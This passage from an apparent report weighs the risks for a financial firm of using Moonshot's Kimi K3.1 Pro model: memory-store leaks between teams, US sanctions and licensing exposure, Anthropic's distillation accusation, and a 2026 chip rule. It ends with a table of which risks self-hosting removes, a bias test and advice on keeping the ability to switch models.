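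Confidential information can also leak between teams inside the firm. Hosted Agents has memory stores that keep files from one session for use in another. If bankers advising on a merger share a memory store with analysts who publish research, the agent could put details of the deal into a public report even if no one sent them to the analysts. The two groups need separate stores, and would also need them if the firm used its own server.

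### The risks of a Chinese supplier

A firm outside China has reason to consider where Moonshot is based, because Chinese authorities have legal means of obtaining data from companies in China. American authorities have similar powers over companies in the United States, and either government may restrict trade with the other's companies. A Shanghai brokerage that relied on an American model would face much the same risks.

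American restrictions on Chinese models are the most immediate concern. In July, the technology blog Interconnected explained how the K3 licence could make them easier to impose. Previously, an American cloud company could download a Kimi model and sell access to it without dealing with Moonshot. Now nearly all cloud companies need a contract with Moonshot. If the government put Moonshot on a sanctions list, or used its powers to block transactions that threaten national security, those contracts would be an obvious target, and the cloud companies' customers could lose the model at short notice.

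A firm that runs the weights for internal use needs no such contract. Interconnected cites Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, who argues that it is unclear whether courts would let the government prohibit the use of freely downloaded weights, because a download might count as an exempt transfer of information. The firm's legal position is stronger than a cloud company's, but the government could still succeed in prohibiting its use of the weights.

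Anthropic has accused Moonshot of distilling its models, which means collecting their answers and training another model to produce similar ones. China Money Network's July summary of a Straits Times report describes the accusation in general terms, as a suggestion that Moonshot benefited from its American rivals' work and investment, and describes Moonshot's response as unclear. Anthropic can check its own usage logs, which outsiders can't, but it also competes with Moonshot. The accusation alone doesn't establish how much Moonshot copied, if anything, or whether any copying affected K3.1 Pro's work in finance.

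A lawsuit or government measure based on the accusation could make the model harder for a bank to use. Downloading the weights doesn't reduce this risk, since anything Moonshot copied would be in them, and the licence offers no protection against infringement claims.

The US chip rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 affects future models more than this one. It requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). Chinese developers had used such data centres abroad to train on Nvidia chips without importing them. The Business Times, in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the time between major releases to double to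 a year or more if it loses this access entirely. K3.1 Pro would still work as well as before, but newer rivals could far outperform it.

| Concern | Does running the weights oneself remove it? |
|---|---|
| Moonshot sees the firm's documents | Yes |
| Moonshot changes or withdraws the model | Yes, for the copy the firm has |
| US sanctions on Moonshot | Only in part |
| Legal consequences of the copying accusation | No |
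| Slower releases because of the chip rule | No |
| Errors or bias from the training | No |
| Responsibility for published research | No |

A firm can test the model for bias by giving it the same invented financial statements twice, once under a Chinese company's name and once under an American company's, and comparing the valuations.

The best protection against the remaining risks is being able to switch models. A firm can keep its written procedures, data connections and test set of past reports in a form that other models can use. One alternative is Tencent's Hy4, which came first in a blind test judged by 213 financial professionals, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* (2026). Hy4 is also Chinese, so a firm worried about American sanctions would want an alternative from another country.
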